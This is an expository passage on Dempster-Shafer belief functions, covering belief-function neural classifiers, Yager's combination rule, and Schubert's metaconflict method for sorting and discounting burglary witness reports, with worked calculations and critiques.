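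A separate term in the training objective rewards agreement between the fine and coarse labels. When the model puts mass on {rose, tulip}, for example, it should also put mass on flower. The tests used CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist 2021, a collection of wildlife photographs whose fine labels are biological families and whose coarse labels are biological classes. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. The table's ranges cover the configurations of the new model that Kilicdere and colleagues list in their main results.

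| Dataset and model | Fine accuracy | Coarse accuracy | Fine ECE | Coarse ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 0.857 | 0.920 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-100, random-set network | 0.849 | 0.923 | 0.115 | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-100, with hierarchy | 0.858–0.860 | 0.925–0.929 | 0.044–0.048 | 0.013–0.016 |
| iNaturalist, softmax | 0.790 | 0.961 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| iNaturalist, random-set network | 0.796 | 0.979 | 0.126 | 0.014 |
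| iNaturalist, with hierarchy | 0.820–0.851 | 0.982–0.986 | 0.067–0.092 | 0.009–0.011 |

On iNaturalist, accuracy on the fine labels rises substantially, by three to six percentage points, but the calibration error for those labels is two to three times as large as with softmax. Kilicdere and colleagues write that this error falls to about 0.009, although in their own results that figure belongs to the coarse labels. They also describe the fine predictions as more spread out than the baseline's, but the measured entropy falls from 0.585 to around 0.1, so the predictions are much more concentrated.

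The training target may be part of the reason. For each picture, it sets the belief to 1 for every focal set that contains the correct label, including the set with only that label. A network that fitted the target perfectly would therefore put all its mass on that single class. The network can also put mass on groups of similar classes, but the target doesn't reward this for a picture that the network could learn to label exactly.

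Agreement between fine and coarse predictions rises from 96 to between 97 and 98 per cent on CIFAR-100, and from 98 to 99 per cent on iNaturalist. Some of this gain comes from a rule applied after training. When the model assigns high confidence to a fine label but low confidence to its parent, the rule replaces the coarse prediction with that parent.

### Sending conflict to the frame

Sulc (2026), in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, avoids the problem of choosing focal sets by allowing only the single classes and the whole frame. With K classes there are K+1 focal sets, however large K is. Three output layers, or heads, examine the same image features and each produces a non-negative amount of evidence eᵢ for every class. Writing E for the total evidence and W for a fixed positive number, each head's masses are:

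m({cᵢ}) = eᵢ/(E+W), m(Θ) = W/(E+W)

A head with no evidence assigns all its mass to the whole frame, and that mass shrinks as evidence accumulates. Similarly, in *Epistemic Generative Adversarial Networks*, Mubashar and Cuzzolin (2026) allow the second network in an image generator to leave some belief uncommitted instead of assigning it all to "real" and "fake".

Dempster's rule causes a practical problem in training when the heads disagree. Training adjusts a network according to how much its output changes when its inputs change slightly. Because the rule divides by 1−k, where k is the conflict, this sensitivity grows without limit as k approaches 1. In Sulc's calculation for two heads that favour different classes, the largest rate of change rises from 1.33 at k = 0.25 to about 5,000 at k = 0.9998. The same instability made the combined diagnosis of Zadeh's two doctors so sensitive to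 a tiny amount of doubt.

Sulc therefore uses a rule that Ronald Yager proposed in 1987, which adds the conflict to the mass on Θ and leaves the other products unchanged. The largest rate of change is then 1 at every level of conflict. On CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten classes, the network with Yager's rule has an accuracy of 94.33 per cent and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.036, compared with 94.26 per cent and 0.042 for an otherwise similar network with Dempster's rule. The difference in accuracy is smaller than the variation between training runs, so Yager's rule does not measurably reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10.

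The mass on Θ also tends to be higher for pictures that people find hard to label. Fifty people had labelled each of the 10,000 test images, and Sulc compared their disagreement with the output of the network, which had not been given their answers. Under Yager's rule, the average mass on Θ rises from 0.008 for the images with the most agreement to 0.043 for those with the least. The rank correlation is a modest 0.278, close to the 0.263 under Dempster's rule. The two rules differ mainly in how much mass they leave on Θ. For the most disputed tenth of the images, Yager's rule leaves 0.044 and Dempster's only 0.005.

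Dempster's rule was better than Yager's at spotting images unlike anything in the training data, scoring 0.912 against 0.860, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, training with Dempster's rule required an artificial lower limit on 1−k. Sulc also tried to make the network learn how much to discount each head. When one head received deliberately corrupted features, the network ranked it as the least reliable but reduced its weight by only about three parts in 100,000.

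Sulc acknowledges that this design cannot put mass on a pair of classes. If two heads disagree about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, Yager's rule assigns their conflicting mass to the whole frame, so the result no longer distinguishes "cat or dog" from "any of the ten". For the jaundice patient, such a design could not put mass on the category "inside the liver".

Yager's rule would give a counterintuitive result for the patient even with that category restored. Applied to the third observation, it moves the conflict of 0.56 to Θ and leaves 0.24 on hepatitis, 0.084 on cirrhosis and 0.036 on the pair. Belief in a liver disease falls from 0.60 to 0.36, even though the test only supports a liver disease. The result also depends on the order of combination. If the doctor first combines the two observations about hepatitis and then adds the one about the liver, the belief is 0.696. Sulc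 found that such effects were tiny in the image classifier, where changing the order altered no prediction on CIFAR-10, but the average conflict there was only 0.022.

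## Two burglaries on Baker Street: which reports belong together

Unlike the doctor in the jaundice case, who knew that every observation came from the same patient, the police in Johan Schubert's burglary example cannot assume that every witness is describing the same burglary. Burglars have broken into a baker's shop at One Baker Street. There are also signs of a break-in at the baker's across the street, at number Two. Nobody has reported one there, and an experienced investigator puts its probability at 0.4. Four witnesses have come forward. The second and fourth are anonymous and do not know that there may have been two burglaries, so they refer to the burglar at the baker's on Baker Street without saying which baker's they mean.

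| Report | Event part | Action part | Mass on the action part | Mass on Θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | The burglar was a brown-haired man who does not work at the shop | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | One or Two | The burglar was a brown-haired man who works at the shop | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Two | A suspicious-looking red-haired man was in the shop | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | One or Two | The burglar was a brown-haired man | 0.5 | 0.5 |

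Report 2 is nonspecific only about the event, while Report 4 is nonspecific in both senses because it leaves open which shop the witness meant and whether the brown-haired man worked there.

The police must not combine reports about different events as if they were about the same one. Reports 1 and 3 could both be true, with a brown-haired burglar at One and a red-haired burglar at Two. But if the police assume a single burglar and apply Dempster's rule, the two reports conflict to degree 0.48, and the support for a brown-haired outsider falls from 0.8 to 0.62, although nothing has cast doubt on the first witness. Combining reports about different events can also wrongly increase support, which is harder to notice when the reports don't conflict. If report 4 is about the burglar at Two, combining it with report 1 raises the support for a brown-haired burglar at One from 0.8 to 0.9.

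The police therefore need to sort the reports into groups, one for each burglary, before combining any of them. The event parts are not enough for this, since two of the four witnesses could have meant either shop. They help only when specific. If two witnesses name One Baker Street, Schubert suggests combining their reports in advance so that the sorting cannot separate them. For the rest, Schubert relies on the conflict between reports, because accounts of different events are more likely to be incompatible than accounts of the same event.

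| Conflict between | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Report 2 | | 0.42 | 0 |
| Report 3 | | | 0.30 |

Reports 1 and 2 conflict on whether the burglar worked at the shop, and report 3 conflicts with all the others on hair colour. The shops named in reports 1 and 3 also differ. These two reports would conflict within a group even if both witnesses had described a red-haired man, because a group stands for one event.

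The 0.56 is 0.8 × 0.7, the probability that both witnesses are right, in which case they cannot be describing the same burglar. Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, points out that conflict can arise because a source is unreliable or because the sources are not observing the same thing, and that combining them at all is wrong only in the second case. Schubert's masses already allow for unreliable witnesses, so the products measure the remaining case, that the witnesses are reliable and the grouping is wrong. This works only if the masses are about right, because a liar with a mass of 0.8 will look like a witness to a different burglary.

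### From conflict to metaconflict

Other researchers had used conflict as a measure of the distance between two reports before Schubert, who credits the idea to Lowrance and Garvey. Schubert's own step was to treat the conflict within a group as a new piece of evidence, one about the sorting and not about the burglar. This evidence has its own small frame with two hypotheses, that the sorting is adequate and that it is not. If the reports in group i have conflict cᵢ, the group contributes a simple support function:

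m(not adequate) = cᵢ, m(Θ) = 1 − cᵢ

If one group is wrong, the whole sorting is wrong, so every group's evidence bears on the same two hypotheses. A group without conflict contributes the vacuous mass function, and a conflict of 1 in any group rules out the sorting.

The investigator's opinion about the number of burglaries gives one more mass function of the same kind. When the reports are sorted into r groups, c₀ is the prior probability that the number of burglaries is not r. The investigator assigns 0.6 to one burglary and 0.4 to two, so c₀ is 0.4 for one group and 0.6 for two. For three or four groups it is 1, because the investigator allows for at most two burglaries.

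Dempster's rule combines these mass functions easily. None of them supports "adequate", so they cannot conflict with each other, and the mass left on Θ is the product of their uncommitted parts. That mass is the plausibility that the sorting is adequate. The metaconflict is 1 minus this plausibility:

Mcf = 1 − (1−c₀)·(1−c₁)·(1−c₂)·…·(1−cᵣ)

The best sorting is the one with the lowest metaconflict, which means the least evidence against it. Every sorting, including the best one, has a belief of 0 because the method yields only evidence against sortings.

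The c₀ term stops the method from splitting the reports indefinitely. A report alone in its group has nothing to conflict with, so without c₀, assigning every witness a separate burglary would always give the lowest possible metaconflict, 0.

Other researchers have used conflict in a similar way. Ayoun and Smets (2001) use the mass on the empty set to work out how many submarines are present and which sensor has detected which submarine. Ristic and Smets (2006) match reports to targets by the plausibility of the whole assignment, which is directly related to conflict.

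### Searching for the best sorting

The four reports can be sorted into one or two groups in only eight ways, few enough to check by hand. The number of ways grows quickly with more reports and groups. In *Cluster-based Specification Techniques in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Schubert illustrates the method with thirteen reports in four groups, which can be sorted in 2,532,530 ways. He therefore proves two theorems that limit which numbers of groups are worth trying, and uses a step-by-step search for each of those numbers.

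By Theorem 1, if r groups have a higher prior probability than some smaller number j, the best sorting into r groups has a lower metaconflict than the best sorting into j. Taking a report out of a group never increases the conflict among the remaining reports, and a report on its own has no conflict. Splitting j groups into r therefore cannot increase the conflict within groups, and the higher prior probability of r lowers the metaconflict. The search can start with the most probable number of groups and ignore all smaller numbers. If the investigator had given two burglaries a probability of 0.6, for example, the search could skip the one-group sorting.

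With Theorem 2, the search can rule out a particular number of groups without sorting the reports into that many. A sorting's metaconflict is never less than the c₀ for its number of groups, because group conflicts can only add to c₀. So once the search finds a sorting whose metaconflict is lower than the c₀ for some other number of groups, it can skip that number.

On Baker Street the search starts with all four reports in one group, since one burglary has the highest prior. To find the conflict by hand, it is easiest to add up the products that do not fall on the empty set. If report 3 is right, none of the others can be, which has probability 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.018. If report 3 is not right, the others are compatible unless reports 1 and 2 are both right, which gives 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.176. The total is 0.194, so the conflict is 0.806 and the metaconflict is:

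Mcf = 1 − 0.6 × 0.194 = 0.884

Theorem 2 now excludes three and four groups, for which c₀ is 1. Two groups have a c₀ of 0.6 and are still possible.

To get from one group to two, the algorithm takes out the report that causes the most conflict. Without report 1, the compatible part of the group rises from 0.194 to 0.49. Removing report 2 would raise it to 0.46, removing report 3 to 0.44, and removing report 4 only to 0.212. So report 1 goes into a new group, leaving a conflict of 0.51 among the other three:

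Mcf = 1 − 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.804

The algorithm then compares all the ways of moving a single report. Moving report 4 to join report 1 would multiply the plausibility of the sorting by 1.18, and moving report 3 would multiply it by 1.06. Moving report 2 would reduce it. So report 4 moves. The groups are now {1, 4}, which has no conflict, and {2, 3}, which has a conflict of 0.42:

Mcf = 1 − 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.768

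The search stops here because no further move reduces the conflict. For the last round, Schubert's paper gives 0.48 as the conflict that report 2 would cause if it joined reports 1 and 4, but calculating it by hand gives 0.56. Both figures are higher than the 0.42 that report 2 causes in its current group, so it stays there either way. Since report 1 names One and report 3 names Two, the group {1, 4} concerns the burglary at One and {2, 3} concerns the possible burglary at Two.

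| Sorting | Product of the (1−cᵢ) | Mcf |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 0.58 | 0.768 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 0.52 | 0.792 |
| {1} and {2, 3, 4} | 0.49 | 0.804 |
| {2} and {1, 3, 4} | 0.46 | 0.816 |
| {3} and {1, 2, 4} | 0.44 | 0.824 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0.308 | 0.877 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0.194 | 0.884 |
| {4} and {1, 2, 3} | 0.212 | 0.915 |

The full list confirms that the search found the best sorting. Reports 1, 2 and 3 all contradict one another, so two of them must share one of the two groups. Reports 2 and 3 go together because they have the smallest conflict of the three pairs. Report 4 contradicts only report 3, so it goes with report 1.

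Sorting the reports changes the conclusions about each shop. With all four reports in one group, the belief in a brown-haired outsider is 0.49 and the belief in a brown-haired employee is 0.29. After sorting, the belief in a brown-haired outsider at One is back to 0.8, and the belief that the burglar there had brown hair is 0.9. The conclusion about Two is much less clear, with 0.48 for a brown-haired employee, 0.31 for a red-haired man and 0.21 uncommitted. The two witnesses in the second group disagree about the man's hair, but they are grouped together because every other arrangement has more conflict.

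The investigator would put reports 2 and 3 in separate groups if a third burglary were likely enough. The groups {1, 4}, {2} and {3} have no conflict, so their metaconflict depends only on the prior. If the probability of two burglaries stayed at 0.4, these three groups would have a lower metaconflict than two groups when the probability of a third burglary was above 0.232.

Schubert acknowledges that the search, which considers only one move at a time, can stop at a sorting that no single move improves even though a better one exists. This can happen at {1, 3} and {2, 4}, one of the seven two-group sortings. Its metaconflict is 0.792, and moving any one report raises it. Reaching the best sorting requires swapping reports 3 and 4 in one step. Schubert's run avoided this problem because it started from a single group. If two burglaries had been the more probable number, the algorithm would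 have started from an arbitrary two-group sorting, which could have been this one.

A detective would reject that sorting because the first witness named shop One and the third named shop Two. Schubert's method treats the shop as part of the witness's report and gives it no more weight than the rest. Putting the two reports together therefore produces a conflict of 0.48 instead of being impossible.

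Moving several reports at once does not always help. Starting from {1} and {2, 3, 4}, moving either report 3 or report 4 alone reduces the metaconflict, but moving both increases it from 0.804 to 0.816 because they contradict each other.

### Low conflict is weak evidence

High conflict between two reports is a reason to separate them, but low conflict is only a weak reason to keep them together. Schubert's *Clustering belief functions based on attracting and conflicting metalevel evidence* describes a conflict of zero as "no indication at all". For example, a report from a witness who saw nothing useful would not conflict with any other report, so it would fit equally well in any group.

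The method also gives no extra weight to striking agreement between reports. Suppose the first and fourth witnesses had both said the burglar had a wooden leg. Few burglars have one, so a detective would take this as strong evidence that both had seen the same man. The conflict between the two reports would still be 0, because the masses contain no information about how common wooden legs are and conflict cannot fall below 0.

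Schubert's later method partly makes up for this by accepting separate evidence that two reports belong together. In one example, two intelligence reports describe objects that seem to belong to different military units, but intercepted messages show that the objects are in contact. The revised metaconflict weighs this attracting evidence against the conflicts. Someone still has to supply the attracting evidence, since comparing the reports does not produce it.

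A test case from target tracking shows how vagueness can distort the result. A track is the accumulated information about one moving object, and the task is to decide which track a new observation belongs to. Dezert, Smarandache and Tchamova, in *On the Blackman's Association Problem*, take up an example by Samuel Blackman with two possible types of target:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Either type |
|---|---|---|---|
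| Track A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Track B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| New observation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The observation is identical to track A, but its conflict with track A is 0.5 and its conflict with track B is only 0.1, so minimizing the metaconflict assigns it to track B. If a second observation arrives that is identical to track B, the method assigns both observations to the wrong tracks. Pairing each observation with the identical track gives a metaconflict of 0.51, compared with 0.19 for the opposite pairing.

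The first observation splits evenly between the two types, so it does not help to tell them apart and should not help to tell the tracks apart either. Dividing track B's missing 0.8 equally between the types gives a probability of 0.5 that the observation and track B are of the same type, which is also the probability for track A. On this view the two tracks should tie, although Dezert and colleagues regard track A as obviously the right answer. The metaconflict is still wrong to favour track B, because track B's only advantage is that less is known about it.

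Blackman's own remedy divides 1−k by the value it would have for a perfect match. This gives the first observation a score of 1 with track A and 0.92 with track B. But the second observation scores 1.8 with track A and 1 with track B, so track B now scores lower even though it matches exactly.

### Identical reports that conflict

The conflict k is positive for Track A and the first observation even though they are identical, as it is for the two people who each put 0.5 on Adam and 0.5 on Ben. Martin concludes from such cases that k is not a proper measure of conflict between sources, since a source should not conflict with itself.

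Schubert anticipated this objection in 1993. Suppose four witnesses have each seen a burglar. Two say the hair was brown and two say it was red, and each report has a mass of 0.5. Combining the two "brown" reports gives a mass of 0.75 for brown, and combining the two "red" reports gives the same mass for red. The two results conflict to degree 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, which is unsurprising.

The same reports can also be combined in a different order, pairing each "brown" with a "red". Each pair has an internal conflict of 0.25, and after rescaling it has a third of its mass on brown, a third on red and a third on Θ. Although the two pairs are identical, combining them produces a conflict of 2/9. The compatible part of all four reports is 0.75 × 0.75 × 7/9 = 0.4375, as in the first order. So the conflict between the identical pairs is part of the ordinary disagreement between the brown and red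 witnesses, and it appears at the last step only because of the order of combination.

This is a good answer for mass functions that come from combining simple support functions, and Schubert claims it only for those. It covers all four Baker Street reports, which are simple support functions, but not track A, because no combination of simple support functions yields an even split between two hypotheses with nothing left on the frame. *Clustering decomposed belief functions using generalized weights of conflict* (Schubert, 2008) extends the approach to other belief functions. It breaks them into simple support functions and their inverses before sorting, and uses extra weights to keep track of which parts came from the same source.

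Martin proposes replacing k with a distance between the two mass functions, multiplied by a factor that falls to zero when the focal sets of one lie inside those of the other. Identical mass functions then have no conflict, and a vacuous one has no conflict with any other. Under the looser of Martin's two definitions of inclusion, both tracks have zero conflict with the first observation, which is the tie suggested above. But this definition depends only on which sets carry mass, not on how much they carry. A witness who puts 0.9 on brown and 0.1 on red therefore has no conflict with one who puts 0.1 on brown and 0.9 on red. For sorting reports, this seems a worse fault than the one the measure corrects.

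### Dividing the prior among seven sortings

A Bayesian would treat the sorting as an unknown and calculate its probability from the reports. The following comparison is this reference's illustration, not one from Schubert's papers. The calculation requires a likelihood for each sorting. The product of the (1−cᵢ) is a reasonable choice because it is the probability that the reliable reports in each group do not contradict each other. Dezert and colleagues likewise describe 1−k as an intuitive likelihood for matching an observation to a track.

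The sortings also need prior probabilities. The investigator's 0.6 for one burglary goes to the single sorting that puts all four reports together. The 0.4 for two burglaries covers seven sortings. If nothing favours any of them, each gets 0.4/7 = 0.057. Multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling gives the third column of the table. The last column shows the results when the 0.4 stays undivided.

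| Sorting | Prior, divided equally | Probability after the reports | Plausibility, prior undivided |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0.600 | 0.404 | 0.305 |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 0.057 | 0.115 | 0.607 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 0.057 | 0.103 | 0.545 |
| {1} and {2, 3, 4} | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.513 |
| {2} and {1, 3, 4} | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.482 |
| {3} and {1, 2, 4} | 0.057 | 0.087 | 0.461 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0.057 | 0.061 | 0.323 |
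| {4} and {1, 2, 3} | 0.057 | 0.042 | 0.222 |

The seven ways of sorting the reports into two groups have a total probability of 0.60, up from 0.40, so there were probably two burglaries. But the most probable single sorting puts all four reports together, with probability 0.40. Schubert's choice comes second with only 0.115, since the 0.60 is divided among seven sortings.

The metaconflict gives a different best sorting because it does not divide the prior among the two-group sortings. Each of them gets the same factor of 1−c₀ = 0.4, as if it were the only one. This makes sense if we treat the investigator's opinion as nonspecific evidence and leave the 0.4 on the whole set of seven, just as we left the theft witness's 0.8 on the set of two brothers.

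We can apply Dempster's rule on a frame in which each hypothesis specifies both a sorting and the culprits. At least one two-group sorting is compatible with the reliable reports unless reports 1, 2 and 3 are all reliable, which has probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336. The product mass left after removing conflict is therefore 0.4 × 0.664 for two burglaries and 0.6 × 0.194 for one, or 0.382 in total. Dividing 1−Mcf for each sorting by 0.382 gives the last column. The ranking is the same as with the metaconflict.

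Those plausibilities are not probabilities, and they add up to far more than 1. Schubert's sorting has a plausibility of 0.607 but a belief of 0, because no combination of reliable reports singles it out. For the one-group sorting, belief and plausibility are both 0.305. The belief that there were two burglaries is 0.695, somewhat higher than the Bayesian probability of 0.60.

The choice of treatment affects how probable a second burglary must be for Schubert's sorting to beat the one-group sorting. The probability must be above 0.25 with an undivided prior and above 0.70 with equal shares. The gap widens as reports accumulate, since thirteen reports can be sorted into two groups in 4,095 ways and each sorting would get a tiny share. To know how likely a particular sorting is, a detective needs the Bayesian figure and some justification for the equal shares. But the two methods rank the seven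 sortings identically, so a detective who has already decided that there were two burglaries does not need to choose between them.

Both calculations rest on a questionable treatment of report 3. The third witness saw a suspicious man at Two Baker Street but did not see a burglary. If there was no burglary at Two, the man may have been a customer, and the report need not contradict anything about One. Suppose we accept this and also take the shops named by the first and third witnesses as certain. If there were two burglaries, only the four sortings that separate reports 1 and 3 remain, and their average likelihood is 0.45. If there was one burglary, it has to account only for reports 1, 2 and 4, and the likelihood is 0.44. The probability of a second burglary is then 0.41, almost exactly the investigator's initial estimate. So most of the apparent evidence for a second burglary came from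 counting the sighting at Two as a rival account of the burglary at One.

Any sorting the police adopt puts report 4 entirely in one group, although its witness could have meant either shop. In the 1996 follow-up, Schubert instead gives each report a degree of membership in each group.

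## Two burglaries on Baker Street: how far each report belongs to each burglary

The best sorting of the four Baker Street reports groups report 1 with report 4 and report 2 with report 3, but report 2 fits almost as well in the other group. Moving it there would lower the plausibility of the sorting only from 0.232 to 0.176. But police who adopt the best sorting use report 2 at full strength for the burglary at Two and ignore it for the burglary at One, which Schubert calls overconfident. The 1996 method calculates how plausible it is that each report belongs to each group, then uses every report in both groups with reduced weight.

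### Evidence against a membership

A group's conflict, c, is evidence that at least one of its reports belongs elsewhere. To see how much of it concerns one particular report, take that report out and call the remaining conflict c*. What remains is evidence that one of the other reports is misplaced. Schubert then looks for a mass x against the removed report's membership which, combined with c*, gives back the original belief that something in the group is misplaced:

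c = c* + x·(1−c*)

x = (c−c*) / (1−c*)

Adding a report to another group raises that group's conflict from c to c*, and the same reasoning gives:

x = (c*−c) / (1−c)

In both cases x is simply the conflict between the report and the combined result of the group's other reports.

A report could also belong to a further burglary that has no group yet. Giving the report a new group changes the number of burglaries, so it raises the conflict c₀, the prior probability that the number of groups is wrong, to a new value c₀*. The mass against the new group is (c₀*−c₀)/(1−c₀). On Baker Street the investigator has ruled out a third burglary, so c₀ rises from 0.6 for two groups to 1 for three, and this mass is 1.

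A report that is alone in its group needs different treatment, because removing it also removes the group. If c₀ falls, Schubert counts the fall as evidence against the report's membership in the group. A rise counts as evidence for the membership, with a mass of c₀/c₀*, where c₀* is the value after the removal. This ratio seems wrong, because it gives less support for keeping the report in its own group the surer the investigator is that there was a second burglary. If the investigator gives two burglaries a probability of 0.9 and one burglary 0.1, removing the second group raises c₀ from 0.1 to 0.9, and the mass in favour of the membership is 0.11. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the mass is 0.96. The problem does not arise on Baker Street, where both groups have two reports.

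### Where reports 1 and 2 belong

Report 1 is in {1, 4}, which has no conflict, so there is no evidence against its membership there. Adding it to {2, 3} raises that group's conflict from 0.42 to 0.788:

x = (0.788−0.42) / (1−0.42) = 0.634

Taking report 2 out of {2, 3} lowers the conflict in that group from 0.42 to 0, which gives evidence of 0.42 against report 2 belonging there. Adding it to {1, 4} raises the conflict in that group from 0 to 0.56, which gives evidence of 0.56 against it belonging there.

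Dempster's rule combines the three masses for a report, one for each existing group and one for the new group. Their product is the support for the claim that the report belongs nowhere. Schubert treats this claim as impossible, so the product is a conflict, k, and the rule rescales by 1−k. The plausibility that the report belongs to group j is then:

Pl(group j) = (1−xⱼ) / (1−k)

k = the product of all the x's for that report

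For report 1, k is 0.634 × 0 × 1 = 0, and the plausibilities are 0.366 for {2, 3} and 1 for {1, 4}. For report 2, k is 0.42 × 0.56 × 1 = 0.2352, so the plausibilities are 0.58/0.7648 = 0.758 for {2, 3} and 0.44/0.7648 = 0.575 for {1, 4}.

| Report | x against {2, 3} | x against {1, 4} | Pl of {2, 3} | Pl of {1, 4} | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.634 | 0 | 0.366 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.758 | 0.575 | 0.2352 |
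| 3 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.750 | 0.595 | 0.2268 |
| 4 | 0.155 | 0 | 0.845 | 1 | 0 |

Report 1 clearly belongs with report 4. Report 4, whose witness said only that the burglar had brown hair, could belong to either group.

These plausibilities reuse information from the search for the best sorting. Schubert moves a report when the move raises the product of the (1−cᵢ), which happens exactly when there is less evidence against the report in the new group. The ratio of report 2's plausibilities is 0.76, the same as the ratio of the products (0.44 and 0.58) for the two sortings that differ only in where report 2 goes. The method therefore compares the best sorting only with those one move away. The closest rival, {1, 3} and {2, 4}, has a product of 0.52, but it doesn't affect the table because it differs from the best sorting by a swap of two reports.

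### Reading the leftover conflict as falsity

A report that belongs to no burglary, existing or new, must be wrong. Schubert therefore calls k the report's degree of falsity and discounts the report using a credibility of 1−k. Report 2's mass on a brown-haired insider falls from 0.7 to 0.535, and report 3's mass on a red-haired man falls from 0.6 to 0.464. Reports 1 and 4 keep their full masses.

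This reading depends on there being no third burglary that the report could describe. If the investigator had assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to there being one, two and three burglaries, the mass against a new group would be 0.75 instead of 1. Report 2's falsity would then be 0.176, because the witness might have been describing a third burglary.

A report that shares a conflict-free group with at least one other report always has a falsity of 0, however badly it fits elsewhere. A slight increase in one witness's credibility can therefore change the sorting and move suspicion to a different witness. If report 2's mass is 0.79, the best sorting is still {1, 4} and {2, 3}, and report 2's falsity is 0.30. At 0.81, the best sorting becomes {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Report 2 now shares a group with a report it agrees with, so its falsity falls to 0, while report 1's rises from 0 to 0.31.

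When the police allow only one group, falsity reduces to (c−c*)/(1−c*). Schubert used this measure in later work, and Klein and Colot (2011), in *Singular sources mining using evidential conflict analysis*, tested it as a way to find reports that disagree with the rest. They object that when there are two or more dissenters, removing one lowers the conflict much less because the others remain. The drop does shrink, but dividing by 1−c* makes up for most of it. Suppose six witnesses say the burglar had brown hair and one says red, each with a mass of 0.9. Removing the dissenter lowers the conflict from 0.90 to 0, so the falsity is 0.90. With two dissenters, removing one lowers the conflict only from 0.99 to 0.90, but dividing the drop of 0.09 by 0.10 gives 0.90 again.

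A more serious weakness, which shows up in their random test sets, is that a strongly committed report can have a high falsity even when it agrees with the majority. In one set of twenty reports about three hypotheses, the combined evidence gave the second hypothesis a belief of 0.81. A report with 0.92 on that hypothesis had a falsity of 0.67, while a report with 0.67 on the first hypothesis, against the majority, had a falsity of only 0.62.

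Schubert's measure still did well at its main task. Klein and Colot repeatedly removed the report with the highest score until no conflict remained, and averaged the number of removals over 100 random sets. For sets of 40 reports, this took 17.9 removals with Schubert's measure, 19.9 with their own and 35.6 with a distance-based measure by Martin and colleagues. With 80 reports, the conflict was too close to 1 for the computer to calculate Schubert's measure.

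### Can a report be discounted by its own conflict?

The falsity of report 2 depends partly on report 2 itself. Its masses of 0.42 and 0.56 are 0.7 × 0.6 and 0.7 × 0.8, and the 0.7 comes from the second witness, so discounting the report by its falsity looks circular.

Schubert's defence is that the evidence about the report is on a separate level from the report itself. The evidence depends on the report, but Dempster's rule never combines the two, so the rule does not require them to be independent. Schubert adds that any discount applied to an individual report, rather than to everything from one source, has to depend on that report.

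A detective can reasonably doubt a witness because the testimony contradicts everyone else's, even though the doubt then depends on the testimony itself.

However, the defence does not cover the step that produces k. Dempster's rule multiplies 0.42 by 0.56 as if the two contradictions were independent, although both occur only if the second witness is right. They occur together when witnesses 1, 2 and 3 are all right, which has probability 0.336, not the product 0.2352.

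The 0.336 is also nonspecific. If there were two burglaries, it shows that at least one of the three reports is wrong, but not which one. Removing this impossible case and rescaling gives each witness a new probability of being right:

| Report | Original mass | After Schubert's falsity discount | After removing the impossible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
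| 3 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The direct calculation casts doubt on all three witnesses. Schubert's method casts no doubt on report 1, because that report happens to be in the same group as one it agrees with. The two methods give almost the same result for report 2.

Schubert does forbid sorting the reports again after the discount, for two reasons. First, a second sorting would produce a second falsity for each report, and discounting by both would treat the two falsities as independent although they come from the same reports. Second, discounting weakens the contradictions that the sorting relies on, so reports about different burglaries are more likely to end up together. On Baker Street, the best two-group sorting is 2.0 times as plausible as a single group of all four reports under the original masses, but only 1.5 times as plausible under the discounted masses.

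### The second discount

The police now want to use each report in both groups, but with less weight where it is less likely to belong. Schubert considered basing this weight on a measure of total uncertainty that adds Dubois and Prade's nonspecificity to an entropy term. That would show how useful a report is across all groups together, whereas the police need to know how far to trust it in one particular group. Schubert instead sets five conditions for the credibility of a report in a group:

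- If the group's plausibility is 0, the credibility is 0.
- If its plausibility is 1 and every other group's is 0, the credibility is 1.
- If its plausibility is a, its belief is 0 and every other group's plausibility is 0, the credibility is a.
- If n groups have plausibility 1 and the rest have 0, the credibility in each of the n groups is 1/n.
- The credibility is never lower than the belief that the report belongs to the group.

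Schubert's formula multiplies a group's plausibility by its share of the total plausibility. When the beliefs are all 0, this gives:

αⱼ = Pl(group j)² / (sum of the plausibilities of all groups)

Report 1 has a credibility of 1/1.366 = 0.732 in {1, 4} and 0.366²/1.366 = 0.098 in {2, 3}. Report 2 has a credibility of 0.431 in {2, 3} and 0.248 in {1, 4}. If a group has a positive belief b, the formula multiplies every group's αⱼ by 1−b and then adds b for that group.

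Other formulas also satisfy the five conditions. Raising the plausibilities to any positive power before calculating the shares would work. Squaring them, for example, increases report 1's credibility in {1, 4} from 0.73 to 0.88.

There is also a problem with the beliefs, which Schubert sets to 0 for all four reports because each piece of evidence only counts against a report belonging to a group. The groups are the only options, so evidence against all but one of them supports the one that is left. Report 1 has a mass of 0.634 against {2, 3} and 1 against a new group, so the belief that it belongs to {1, 4} should be 0.634. Schubert includes this kind of support for a report that is alone in its group, but not for other reports.

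Once the beliefs are corrected, the case in the third condition cannot occur, because a group has a belief of 1 if no other group is plausible. The formula can also violate the fifth condition. If a report had a mass of 0.9 against each of the two groups and a third group was impossible, the belief that it belonged to each group would be 0.474, but its credibility would be only 0.263.

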